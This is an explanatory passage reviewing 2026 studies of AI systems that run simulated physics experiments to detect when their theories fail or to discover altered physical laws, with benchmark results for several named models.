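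A learner can sometimes detect that a theory is missing without knowing what it is. *Learning to Outgrow a Theory* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs experiments on simulated physical processes and changes its type of model only when the evidence rejects the current one. In 200 cases where the true mechanism lay outside everything the system could express, it correctly reported that its library was insufficient 88% of the time and accepted a false model 5.5% of the time.

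The system can reject a model only if it has an alternative that predicts the data better, though that alternative may also be wrong. For example, an alternative that only counted heads and tails would never reveal that the coin alternates, because it would predict no better than the fair coin does. *Sheaf-Theoretic Transport and Obstruction for Detecting Scientific Theory Shift in AI Agents* (Olivieri and Hernández, 2026) similarly tests whether a theory needs adjustment or a new element, but it supplies the candidate changes and explicitly does not address open-ended invention.

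*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) gives models less help. They run experiments in simulated worlds and are warned that the laws of physics may differ from ours, but not told how. The best of eleven models passed about half of the worlds. The models consistently failed when they had to infer something hidden, such as an unseen type of particle or an extra dimension.

In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed even the warning. They put models in a simulated room, invited them to explore freely and altered one physical law in each of 14 scenes. In one scene, a force drives a red ball north, but pushing or throwing any object switches the force off for a while. OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra noticed the ball start to move unexpectedly, dropped its planned experiment and worked out the law. Gemini-3.7-Flash saw the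 ball restart in a similar way but carried on with its plan.

GPT-6-Astra discovered the altered law in 16.7% of runs, and the other eleven models never did. A discovery had to be both correct and supported by the model's experiments, so a model could identify the law and still score zero. Claude Opus 5 identified it in 16.7% of runs, but none of its reports passed the check on evidence. When Yang and colleagues told GPT-6-Astra that laws might be altered and added a clue about the scene, its discoveries rose from 7 in 42 runs to 12 in 42 (28.6%), an increase that could easily be due to chance.
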